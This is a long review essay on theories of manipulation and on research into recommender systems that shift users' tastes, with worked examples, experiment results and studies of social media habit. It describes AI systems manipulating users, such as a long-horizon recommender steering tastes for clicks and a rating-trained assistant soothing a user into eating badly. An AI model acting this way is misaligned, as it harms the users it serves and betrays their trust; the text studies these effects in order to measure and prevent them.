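Sunstein also argues from welfare that, because people usually know what is good for them, a choice someone else has manipulated is more likely to serve the manipulator. Even if this argument is weaker for a fifteen-year-old, who may not know what is good for her, the tea company chose the moment by what would sell and is in no position to choose for her.

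### Faulty states of mind

Robert Noggle's theory of manipulation begins with what goes wrong in the victim's mind. In the original 1996 version, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, people's beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves a lever away from its ideal setting. On Noggle's view, the two main forms of manipulation are trickery, which induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure, such as nagging or threatening to sulk.

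The tea advertisement encourages a desire the girl has little reason to have, and perhaps more shame than a bad photograph deserves. The theory also explains why some appeals to guilt seem fair. If the son had promised to come home for Christmas and then forgotten, his mother could remind him of the promise, and his guilt would suit the situation. She would be manipulating him only if she tried to make him feel guiltier than he should.

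Whether an ad is manipulative can depend on whose ideals we use. Noggle uses the manipulator's own beliefs about what the other person ought to think, want and feel, while Barnhill uses what is actually in that person's interest. If the tea seller sincerely believes that every girl should want to be thinner, he isn't manipulating the girl by Noggle's definition, because he is trying to give her a desire he thinks she ought to have, though he may well be by Barnhill's.

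This case is difficult for Noggle's account because the girl felt worthless before the advertisement arrived, so the advertiser didn't cause her insecurity. A defender of Noggle could reply that the advertisement gave her a new faulty desire, the desire for the tea. That seems right, but it makes the timing matter only because it helped to produce the desire. Many people would object to the timing in itself, even if the girl had scrolled past without wanting anything.

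The martini friends create a desire for something you have reason to avoid, so Noggle's theory implies that they are manipulating you, while Susser and colleagues say "surely not". Noggle would accept this implication, since one of his own examples is Satan openly tempting Christ in the wilderness. People's intuitions about open temptation seem to differ, so those intuitions are a poor reason to reject either theory.

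### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls the trickery view the most influential account of manipulation. He agrees that it avoids counterexamples that undermined rival accounts based on hidden influence or on bypassing reason, but he thinks it still fails. His own account is based on how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method that will work, without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing it.

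A tea company shows a girl an advertisement after she deletes a photograph, because girls buy more tea then. The company doesn't consider whether she has any reason to buy it, so it is manipulating her even if every word in the advertisement is true. By contrast, a doctor might show a smoker a frightening picture of damaged lungs to convey what smoking does. This isn't manipulation, because the doctor cares whether the smoker has a reason to quit.

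This definition seems to cover too much. A man who lights candles before his date arrives wants her to relax, and doesn't care whether the candles give her a reason to. It would be odd to group him with the tea company. Klenk can answer that manipulation isn't always wrong, and Jongepier and Klenk say it can be morally unproblematic or even desirable. But then showing that an advertisement is manipulative doesn't show that it is wrong. The case against the tea company would need something more, such as the harm to the girl or the use of her distress.

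The accounts agree about the tea advertisement, but not about the guilt trip or the friends who secretly posted articles:

| What makes influence manipulative | Tea advertisement | Open guilt trip | Articles posted by friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Yes | No | Yes |
| It does not engage or respect reflection | Yes | Usually | Probably not, since they give you something to weigh |
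| It induces a faulty state of mind | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | No, if the articles are accurate |
| It is indifferent to reasons | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't care whether he deserves it | No, if they picked the articles for what they explain |

### Manipulated but still autonomous

Susser and colleagues think manipulation mainly harms autonomy, because it leads people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated.

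In one example, Johannes creates an app called Breakthrough to free people from convention. It reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and encourages users to reconsider them. Cordula, an avid user, drops several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons, endorses them, and responds well to new ones, so she meets the usual philosophical conditions for autonomy. Yet the app seems to have far too much power over her life.

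They also make a more general argument. Whenever a person endorses what she does, we can ask how she came to endorse it, and then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it. Manipulation could have entered at any stage, so if autonomy required every stage to be free of it, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

Cordula's story is not very strong evidence on its own, because she chose the app for this purpose and Susser and colleagues could deny that anyone manipulated her. The word-game player who became proud of his craving is a better example. The company secretly tested its praise, which looks like manipulation on any of the accounts, yet the player approves of wanting to play and can give sensible reasons for it.

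If Klenk and Hancock are right, a critic who shows that an app manipulates its users still has to show that those users lost some autonomy. The pair want researchers to study empirically which experiences with online technology lead people to feel that their autonomy is compromised.

### A craving produced in the open

People who understand these products still have trouble putting them down. Jongepier and Klenk, who edited a book on online manipulation, admit that one of them installed screen-time warnings but "happily clicks" to ignore them and keeps scrolling. The other deleted email from a phone but keeps logging back in through the browser.

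Suppose the company gives a full explanation to the woman who opens its video app at ten. It tells her in a notice that software ranks the clips by how long she is likely to watch, that she watches longest after eleven, and that after six weeks many people open the app more often than they would like. She understands the notice and carries on. Six weeks later she craves the app and wishes she didn't, so by Frankfurt's test she does not endorse the craving.

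On the hidden-influence account, the company hasn't manipulated her, even if she isn't thinking about the notice at 11:20. The definition Susser shares with Roessler and Nissenbaum requires that she couldn't easily become aware of the influence, and she could do so by putting the phone down and thinking for ten seconds. Susser does argue, in *Invisible Influence*, that people stop noticing any technology they are used to, just as someone hammering attends to the nail and not the hammer. He adds that an app can change the options it presents for each user. His suggestion that designers should sometimes make technology less seamless might still help her. For example, the app could stop after every tenth clip until she chose to continue.

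Anyone who accepts the hidden-influence account of manipulation and still objects to the feed needs a separate idea of exploitation. This wouldn't be hard to add, since exploiting people's weaknesses is already half of the definition. They could say that the company takes advantage of a user's tiredness for profit, and that telling her about it doesn't make it fair.

For Sunstein, whether the feed is manipulative depends on which decision we look at. The user had plenty of opportunity to reflect when she read the notice, but she has almost none when each clip starts automatically as the last one ends. Since his older definition depends on whether an influence engages reflection *sufficiently*, it seems reasonable to call the feed somewhat manipulative, and more so if the company makes it hard to leave. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein calls needless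 barriers of that kind manipulation by a thousand cuts.

Noggle's theory gives a clearer answer if she has stopped enjoying the clips. She then has a strong desire for something she has little reason to want, because it brings her little pleasure and makes her lose sleep, and the notice doesn't change that. If she still enjoys them a lot, the company can argue that she has a good reason to watch, and we would have to weigh the enjoyment against the lost sleep. There may also be pressure if the feed keeps her watching after she has judged that she should stop.

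On Klenk's account, the feed is manipulative however much she enjoys it, because the software picks each clip to keep her watching, whether or not she has any reason to watch it. The company did give her reasons in the notice, but it didn't change the ranking. But software could pick clips the same way for a man who watches three climbing videos, closes the app and never thinks about it again. To explain why her case is worse, we have to consider her craving and the harm it does her.

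This disagreement matters for regulation. A regulator who thinks manipulation must be hidden will ask for clear notices, and a company could comply without weakening anyone's craving. The other accounts imply that the company would have to change the feed. Barnhill, in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, suggests that philosophers should spend less time on whether an influence counts as manipulation and more on what worries people when they call it that. With the open feed, people probably worry about lost sleep and unwanted craving, and researchers can measure both without agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

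### Manipulation that nobody intended

If the newspaper was right, Facebook executives had a plan to help advertisers reach insecure teenagers, but the same thing could happen without a plan. A system that learns from clicks which advertisement to show each user might show girls more advertisements for slimming products just after they delete a photograph, because they tend to click on them then. No engineer need have looked at the pattern, and the word "insecure" need not appear in the code. The company could truthfully say that it offers no tools for targeting people by emotional state. One of the employees whose messages Grassley published seems to have had a related worry, calling the matter "a slippery slope" because there was some behavioural targeting.

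Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional. The company in this example intends to sell advertising, not to exploit anyone's insecurity, so on a strict reading it manipulates no one. It would count as manipulating if an employee noticed the pattern and managers kept it because it was profitable. But it would be strange if the girl's complaint were valid only when someone at the company had noticed the pattern.

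The other accounts differ in how easily they extend to software. Noggle's original version requires a manipulator with beliefs about what other people ought to want, which a click-prediction model probably lacks. Barnhill's version requires only that the influence move the girl's desires away from what is in her interest. Sunstein's 2025 definition does not require a plan either, so it can apply to AI systems whether or not they have intentions. The description of manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does include a goal, but a system's training objective may be close enough to one.

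A system trained only on clicks is indifferent to reasons, as Klenk's account requires of manipulation. But so is a vending machine, and nobody thinks it manipulates people. Unlike a vending machine, the advertising system selects among many ways of influencing the girl according to how well they work on people like her.

In Jongepier and Klenk's book, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent. It resembles collective action, and nobody can trace it to any one person's intentions. In another chapter, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson suggest that we might speak *as if* machines could manipulate us, even if they literally can't, and propose asking what purpose we want the concept of manipulation to serve.

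Protecting teenagers doesn't depend much on whether anyone meant to exploit them, because they see the same advertisement either way. Intent matters more when deciding whom to blame or punish, which requires knowing who understood what the system was doing and when. Some AI researchers treat intent as one of four separate axes, along with the system's incentives, covertness and harm. A company could then be responsible for fixing a system before anyone had shown that the company meant to do wrong.

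## A recommender that changes tastes to make them easier to satisfy

A recommender can get more clicks by predicting a user's tastes more accurately, or by shifting them toward things that are easier to supply. Researchers call the second process an induced preference shift, meaning a change in a user's preferences caused by what a system showed her. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, as could the advertisements that appeared after girls deleted photographs.

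### Thirty days of genre A or genre B

Suppose a video app recommends one video a day to a new user, from one of two genres. When it recommends genre A, she clicks with probability 0.5. When it recommends genre B, she clicks with probability 0.3 the first five times and 0.8 after that.

A system that looks one day ahead compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A. Because she still hasn't seen any B, the comparison is the same the next day, and the system shows A all month. It gets 30 × 0.5 = 15 expected clicks. A system that plans for the whole month shows B and gets 21.5 expected clicks: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in the first five days and 25 × 0.8 = 20 in the other 25.

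Showing B instead of A loses one click in total over the first five days, then gains 0.3 clicks on each later day. Over an eight-day plan, A still gets more clicks, 4.0 to 3.9, but over any plan of nine days or more, B does. The system can find this out without a concept of taste, just by learning from its data that people who have seen a lot of B click more. The calculation is the same whether B is cello music or clips of strangers shouting at each other.

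In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes bring a platform more engagement than others. The platform may have more videos that satisfy those tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Recommenders were traditionally optimised only for the next click, but companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

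A company can also get long-term effects from a system that plans only for the short term. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that engineers keep retraining and adjusting their systems, and that this process may favour whatever raises profits in the long run. For example, an engineer might test forty versions of a system that plans only one day ahead and keep the one whose users are most active after three months. That version may be the one that happens to change people's tastes, even though none of the forty was planning that far ahead.

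### Predicting the shift and charging for it

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate these shifts before releasing a new recommender. Their method trains a neural network on records of what an existing system showed people and what they chose. The network first estimates each user's current tastes, then predicts their next choice by assuming that people more often pick the things they value more. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the training data can correct the network only when it gets a choice wrong.

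The researchers then use the network to simulate a user. The new recommender offers a list of items, the network predicts which one she picks, and the program adds that pick to her history and estimates her tastes again. By repeating this many times, the researchers forecast how the new system would change the tastes of people who have never used it.

To decide which changes are worrying, the researchers named two "safe shifts" they were willing to trust and treated large departures from them as suspect. They didn't try to define bad shifts. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. The other is "natural" change, which they defined as how her tastes would move if she saw a random selection of items.

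The researchers can then value everything she picks by her tastes at that moment, by her initial tastes, and by her natural tastes. A system that gains engagement by changing people's tastes will do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. To penalise this, they train the system on the sum of all three.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true tastes only in simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, the researchers made users' choices less random, so that a recommender would do better by moving users there. The network was trained on 7,500 sequences of ten choices.

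The long-horizon system drove users away from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region. The short-sighted system did the same thing to a lesser degree. These are the scores, averaged over 1,000 runs (the totals include some rounding):

| System | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
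| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system gets the most engagement of the four, but it is worse than useless when judged by the tastes people started with. The penalty fixed that problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The researchers call this loss slight, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

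The table relies on the simulated users' true tastes, which no real company would know. When the researchers trained the systems on the network's forecasts instead, the penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimate was nearly right for the penalised system, but for the unpenalised system it was 7.17, more than twice the true total. The forecast was therefore least accurate for the system that changed users most, which is where a company would most need it to be accurate.

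The researchers also chose a setting in which changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's performance. Their results show that the method can detect a manipulative recommender, but they say nobody has yet measured how often real systems behave this way.

A simple version of the penalty works in the thirty-day example. Suppose the company treats the user's initial tastes as safe and, for each of the 25 later days, subtracts the 0.5 rise in her probability of clicking B, multiplied by a weight *w*. Showing B then scores 21.5 − 12.5*w*, while showing A still scores 15 because it doesn't change her tastes. A scores higher once *w* exceeds 6.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.52. A weight of 0.6 therefore keeps the recommender from steering her towards the shouting strangers, but the same weight would also stop it from introducing her to the cello.

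### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The penalty deals with one way a system might manipulate people. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues tried to describe the whole range, including cases where the designers intended nothing. They found that definitions of manipulation vary along four axes, and they reviewed how researchers might measure each one:

| Axis | Meaning | Proposed measurement |
|---|---|---|
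| Incentive | Influencing the user raises the reward that the system receives in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action, through the user's state, to the reward |
| Intent | The system's behaviour reflects a process of planning for some objective | Change how people respond to the system, and see whether it adapts in a way that keeps up its influence |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Ask users, or test how well they understand the system |
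| Harm | The user is worse off than if the system had not acted | Compare her with an estimate of how she would have changed without the system |

The system that plans for thirty days has an incentive to show B, because doing so changes the user's tastes in a way that brings in later clicks. It may not act on that incentive, though, if it has too little data or training to learn that showing B leads to those clicks.

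To test for intent, an engineer could alter the simulated users so that seeing B no longer makes them click on it more, and then retrain the system. If the system switches to A, it was showing B to make users click on it more, but if it still shows B, something else explains the choice. Carroll and colleagues stress that using the word "intent" here implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

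Covertness is hard to measure. The user can see that she is getting a lot of B, but she probably doesn't know that the app used the first five days to make her easier to satisfy later. If a researcher asks whether the app has been changing her tastes, her answer may be wrong, or she may say yes because the question suggested it. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, and that influence people know about and don't assent to is coercion. Their claim about coercion has the same weakness as Susser and colleagues' answer about open guilt trips, because an app that announces how it will hook people still doesn't force them to do anything.

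Harm depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and so does the penalty.

### No neutral course of change

*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots keep up with people's changing preferences, cites psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, roles and life events. A new father who starts watching videos about infant sleep has a new interest that his feed didn't cause. If the company blamed the feed for every change in his tastes since he signed up, it would penalise the recommender for adapting to that interest.

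So the company needs to estimate how the user would have changed without the recommender, which depends on what he would have had instead. Carroll and colleagues mention a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference even in the thirty-day example. A random feed would show the user B about every other day, so she would have had her five days of exposure after about ten days. From day eleven, clicking on B with probability 0.8 would count as her natural taste. The planning system produces that taste on day six, so the company would penalize it for only five days instead of 25, and showing B would still score higher until the penalty's weight passed 2.6. If the company also penalized the system for changing her tastes less than a random feed would, showing A all month would incur the larger penalty, and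 showing B would score higher at any weight. But if the baseline is no platform, and she would never have come across B elsewhere, the threshold is 0.52 again.

We can't judge a recommender just by comparing its effects with how people's preferences would have changed without it, because a natural change can be a bad one. Carroll and colleagues raise the case of people who would have become more polarised without the system. By that standard, a recommender that kept their views as they were would be departing from the safe course.

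### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the random-feed baseline for a different reason. Some people welcome the changes a recommender causes, and causal analysis cannot distinguish those changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a feed of mushroom recipes that gradually gave him a taste for them, but a company that penalised every departure from his natural tastes would prevent that change.

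One proposal is for recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. People also have preferences about what changes them. A man might be happy to acquire a taste for jazz from a friend but unhappy to get it from a company with a warehouse full of jazz records. Ideally, the system would predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for consent before making it, much as film ratings warn people about what they are about to see.

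This avoids part of the baseline problem. If a woman says she doesn't want to care more about celebrity quarrels, a feed that makes her care more goes against her wishes, whatever a random feed would have done. The company would still need some comparison to know that the feed caused the change, but it wouldn't have to assume that the natural course of her tastes was good.

Some evidence suggests that people can answer questions about their future selves. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. But guessing how much I'd like a film is easier than guessing how I'd feel about being someone who watches six a week.

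Companies could start by asking users simple questions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed, though the company would have a conflict of interest over some of the answers. Users can currently find it hard to reject even a topic. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that marking a video as "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to stop unwanted content, but that TikTok had buried the option in its interface.

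Ashton and Franklin raise the main objection to their own proposal, that a recommender might change the meta-preferences too. They cite work suggesting that these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easy they are to shift. The example of the word-game player suggests that they can shift, since he approves of the change in December but might have refused it if the company had asked him in January.

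It seems best to ask people both before and after their tastes change, and to treat matching answers as good evidence. When the answers conflict, the company has to decide which to follow.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this conflict mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Researchers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, but in this paper it depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

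In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's valuations at each step, showing him the theories totals 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so it will show them whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to do this and the later Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best by both standards.

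The researchers also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward would be higher after the change than the best average without it, the system's best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the person. The thirty-day example fits, since the average is 0.8 clicks a day after the change and 0.5 without it, and any horizon of nine days or more is long enough.

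Planning ahead can also help a recommender avoid some forms of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but hurts the platform later, when users stop trusting what they see, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will keep recommending it. Avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

The researchers compared eight rules for deciding whose tastes should count. Here they are with the choice that each would make in the thirty-day example, assuming that without the app the user would see neither genre:

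| Tastes that count | Choice | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | B | Rewards changing her |
| Those she ends up with | B | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
| Those she started with | A | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | A | Cannot improve on her natural course |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course alone | A | May allow almost nothing |
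| Those she has today, ignoring the future | A | Still rewards clickbait |
| Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to pick them |
| All that she could come to have, none of which may do worse than without the system | Either | May allow nothing at all |

The second rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it nags her, so it supports her in eating badly. She ends up truly content, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

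The third rule can also lead to influence that people come to hate, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would be miserable and want to stop. A system following this rule counts only his original wishes, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The last rule, which the researchers devised themselves, allows a system to influence someone only if she would be at least as well off as without the system, judged by every set of tastes she might come to have. It then rules out any option that is worse than another by all of those sets of tastes. In the thirty-day example, a month of A is worth 15 clicks by either set of tastes, while a month of B is worth 9 by her original tastes and 24 by her later ones. Both are better than having no app, and neither is better than the other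 by both sets of tastes, so the rule permits either. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing.

Economists who evaluate advertising face the same choice, since they can judge it by people's tastes before or after a campaign. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule will resolve it, but they note that people often help one another acceptably without one. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about changing one's own tastes, such as the wish to like mushrooms. Adding such preferences would help with the case of Alice, who told the assistant at the outset to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

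### What displayed predictions do to ratings

None of this shows that real recommenders change people's tastes. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments on ratings. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Before watching, some read a recommender's prediction that they would give it 1.5, and others read a prediction of 4.5. The low-prediction group gave it 2.78 on average, the high-prediction group 3.48, and people who saw no prediction 3.22.

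The researchers had made up those predictions. In a second experiment, with 197 people, they used a real recommender and raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 points, and the ratings again moved in the same direction. In a third, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

This probably wasn't a change in taste. The predictions had about the same effect when people saw them after the episode, so they probably influenced how people rated it rather than how much they laughed. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version still under test, the difference between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nobody checked whether people still felt the same way a week later, and preferences constructed for a single decision can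 fade sooner than that.

The results do cast doubt on the data that recommenders learn from. If a system predicts a rating of 4.5 and the user then gives 4, the prediction looks accurate partly because it influenced her rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced this effect, but no design eliminated it.

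### Bots that watch YouTube

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes conflicting audits of whether YouTube leads people to more extreme politics. One found that the recommender created filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. Another, covering 800 political channels, found that it favoured mainstream ones.

Many audits of recommender systems use bots that click on whatever the system suggests, which real people don't do. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead simulated users who chose according to their own preferences, and these users watched less extreme material than they would have without a recommender.

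*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) got around this by starting from the viewing histories of real Americans. For each of 125 histories, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos, four bots watched the same sixty videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next sixty videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picking at random from the sidebar, and one picking at random from the homepage.

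The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about thirty videos, but a few remained on the homepage, where they faded more slowly for bots with longer histories.

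This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't moving people towards extremes faster than they were going by themselves, at least on desktop computers and after the company changed the algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about induced preference shifts, partly because a bot has no tastes to change. The researchers treat the real person's choices as her own preferences, but she had been using YouTube before the study began. If its recommendations had changed her tastes years earlier, the researchers would count the new tastes as hers.

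Studies that follow real people for many months are more relevant here. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that in these studies, viewing of radical videos doesn't rise over time on average and closely matches what the same people look at elsewhere online. So for political extremism, YouTube seems mostly to follow tastes. This finding may not apply to the late-night viewer, though, because someone can become more attached to an app without changing her opinions.

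### Tastes that people discover

Recent work on TikTok doesn't fit the simulation in which everyone ends up in one place. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that each user spends much of the day's viewing on a small number of topics, but that these topics change often and never settle. Feeds also became more individual over time instead of converging on whatever was popular. Still, a person's topics could change every week while her desire to open the app grew steadily. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, though it did find that watching some videos for longer was enough to change the feed.

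The best recent evidence from real users is a large randomised experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content, which unintentionally made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The recommender had used people's responses to the campaign as new data about them and made lasting changes to their feeds.

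This resembles the thirty-day example, in which a few days of exposure lead to extra clicks for a long time afterward. But the study attributes the effect to the recommender adapting to people, and suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to uncover previously unknown tastes. If the user would always have loved B but had never seen it, her probability of clicking would still rise from 0.3 to 0.8. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment with films, found that much of a recommendation's influence comes from giving people information about things they know little about.

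*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that more experience doesn't necessarily teach people what they like. People can learn their tastes from a varied selection, but someone who sees only a narrow one may keep overrating it because she has nothing to compare it with. A recommender that showed her only one kind of content might leave her convinced that it was what she had always wanted.

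A platform could learn more by randomly assigning new users to a recommender that plans either one day or ninety days ahead. After three months, it would give both groups the same varied feed for several weeks and see whether their choices still differed. It could also ask everyone, at the start and end, which tastes they would like to have. Outsiders can't run this experiment because it requires control of the recommender. A company that ran it would have little reason to publish the results, because proof that its system manipulated people would probably harm the company, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023.

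## Experiments on social media use that people wish to cut

Outside researchers who can't change a company's recommender can still pay people to use an app less, or give them a way to limit their own use, and observe the results. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) did both in *Digital Addiction* to find out how much of their time on social media people would not have chosen in advance.

They defined digital addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that she uses it more today than she would have chosen beforehand. Either can occur alone. A man who practises the piano daily may form a habit he is glad of, and a guest may overeat at a wedding without forming a habit.

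### Payments and self-imposed limits

In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Everyone installed software that recorded, every five seconds, which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on them.

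The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since otherwise the difference should have vanished when the payments ended.

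Separately, a random 60 per cent of participants got a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When time ran out, some could override the limit at once, some had to wait up to twenty minutes, and some couldn't override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, and someone who always stuck to her plans would have had no reason to. Yet 89 per cent set limits below their usual use at some point, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

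The experiment needed both the payments and the limits because many people would skip Instagram for money even if they didn't otherwise want to cut down. The limits came with no reward, so people who used them were probably trying to hold themselves to a plan.

Participants partly understood their own behaviour. They correctly predicted that the effect of the payments would last. But when they learned three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they hardly cut down early, although doing so would have made the later cut easier. The control group also underestimated its future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded everyone of their recent use.

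### From 24 minutes a day to 48

Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, and the difference comes from their model of habit.

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. According to the estimates, each minute of regular daily use forms enough habit to add about another half minute. So if temptation adds 24 minutes directly, the resulting habit adds about 12, the habit from those 12 adds about 6, and so on. The total is 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + …, or about 48 minutes a day.

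This calculation assumes that habits fade at a constant rate, that use falls in a straight line as its price rises, and that the limits removed temptation completely. The last assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since people who can override a limit are likely to still feel some temptation. A more serious problem is that the limits' effect shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, when it should have grown if they were weakening people's habits. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 22 minutes they measured directly therefore seem much more reliable than the calculated 48.

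Neither number necessarily applies to everyone. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. About half the phone time freed by the limits went to other apps. Participants also differed widely from the average. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

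None of this shows that the companies' designs were responsible, because the experiment didn't change any of the apps. People also consume more than they planned of other products, such as crisps. When participants set limits, they cut more time from web browsers than from YouTube or Instagram, even though a browser has no feed of its own to keep people scrolling. This was partly because they spent more time in browsers to begin with. The lasting effect of the payments could come from lost contact with friends online or from a weaker urge to look.

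To tell whether a particular feature, such as autoplay, is to blame, researchers would need to compare versions of an app with and without it, but most experiments by outsiders switch off the whole product. In a trial that Allcott and others published in 2025, people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for five weeks, which improved their reported well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, a very small amount. That result can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of friends, advertisements or endless scroll. Two experiments published in 2026, the YouTube Shorts test of a new ranking measure and the campaign that promoted socially beneficial content, did change live feeds. They measured enjoyment and engagement, but not whether people would have chosen to watch less. Evidence about that choice would bear directly on design, which a Los Angeles jury blamed in March 2026.

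### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain how a feed could go wrong even if the company only wanted its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest hoped he would take it away.

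In the model, the user has two selves. The reflective self wants to watch for a while and then do something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the current clip. If that clip appeals to it enough, the user goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to stop.

Suppose each clip lasts a minute, and a minute spent on something else is worth 1 to the viewer. A clip that her reflective self wants is worth 2, so watching it leaves her 1 better off. Once her reflective self has had enough, further clips are worth nothing, so each leaves her 1 worse off. On the original feed, this happens after five clips on average. From then on, each clip has a one-in-two chance of hooking her into watching another, which adds one unwanted clip on average.

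The company then tries two changes. Better clips keep the reflective self interested for eight clips instead of five. More tempting clips still interest the reflective self for only five, but they hook the impulsive self four times in five, which raises the average number of unwanted clips from one to four.

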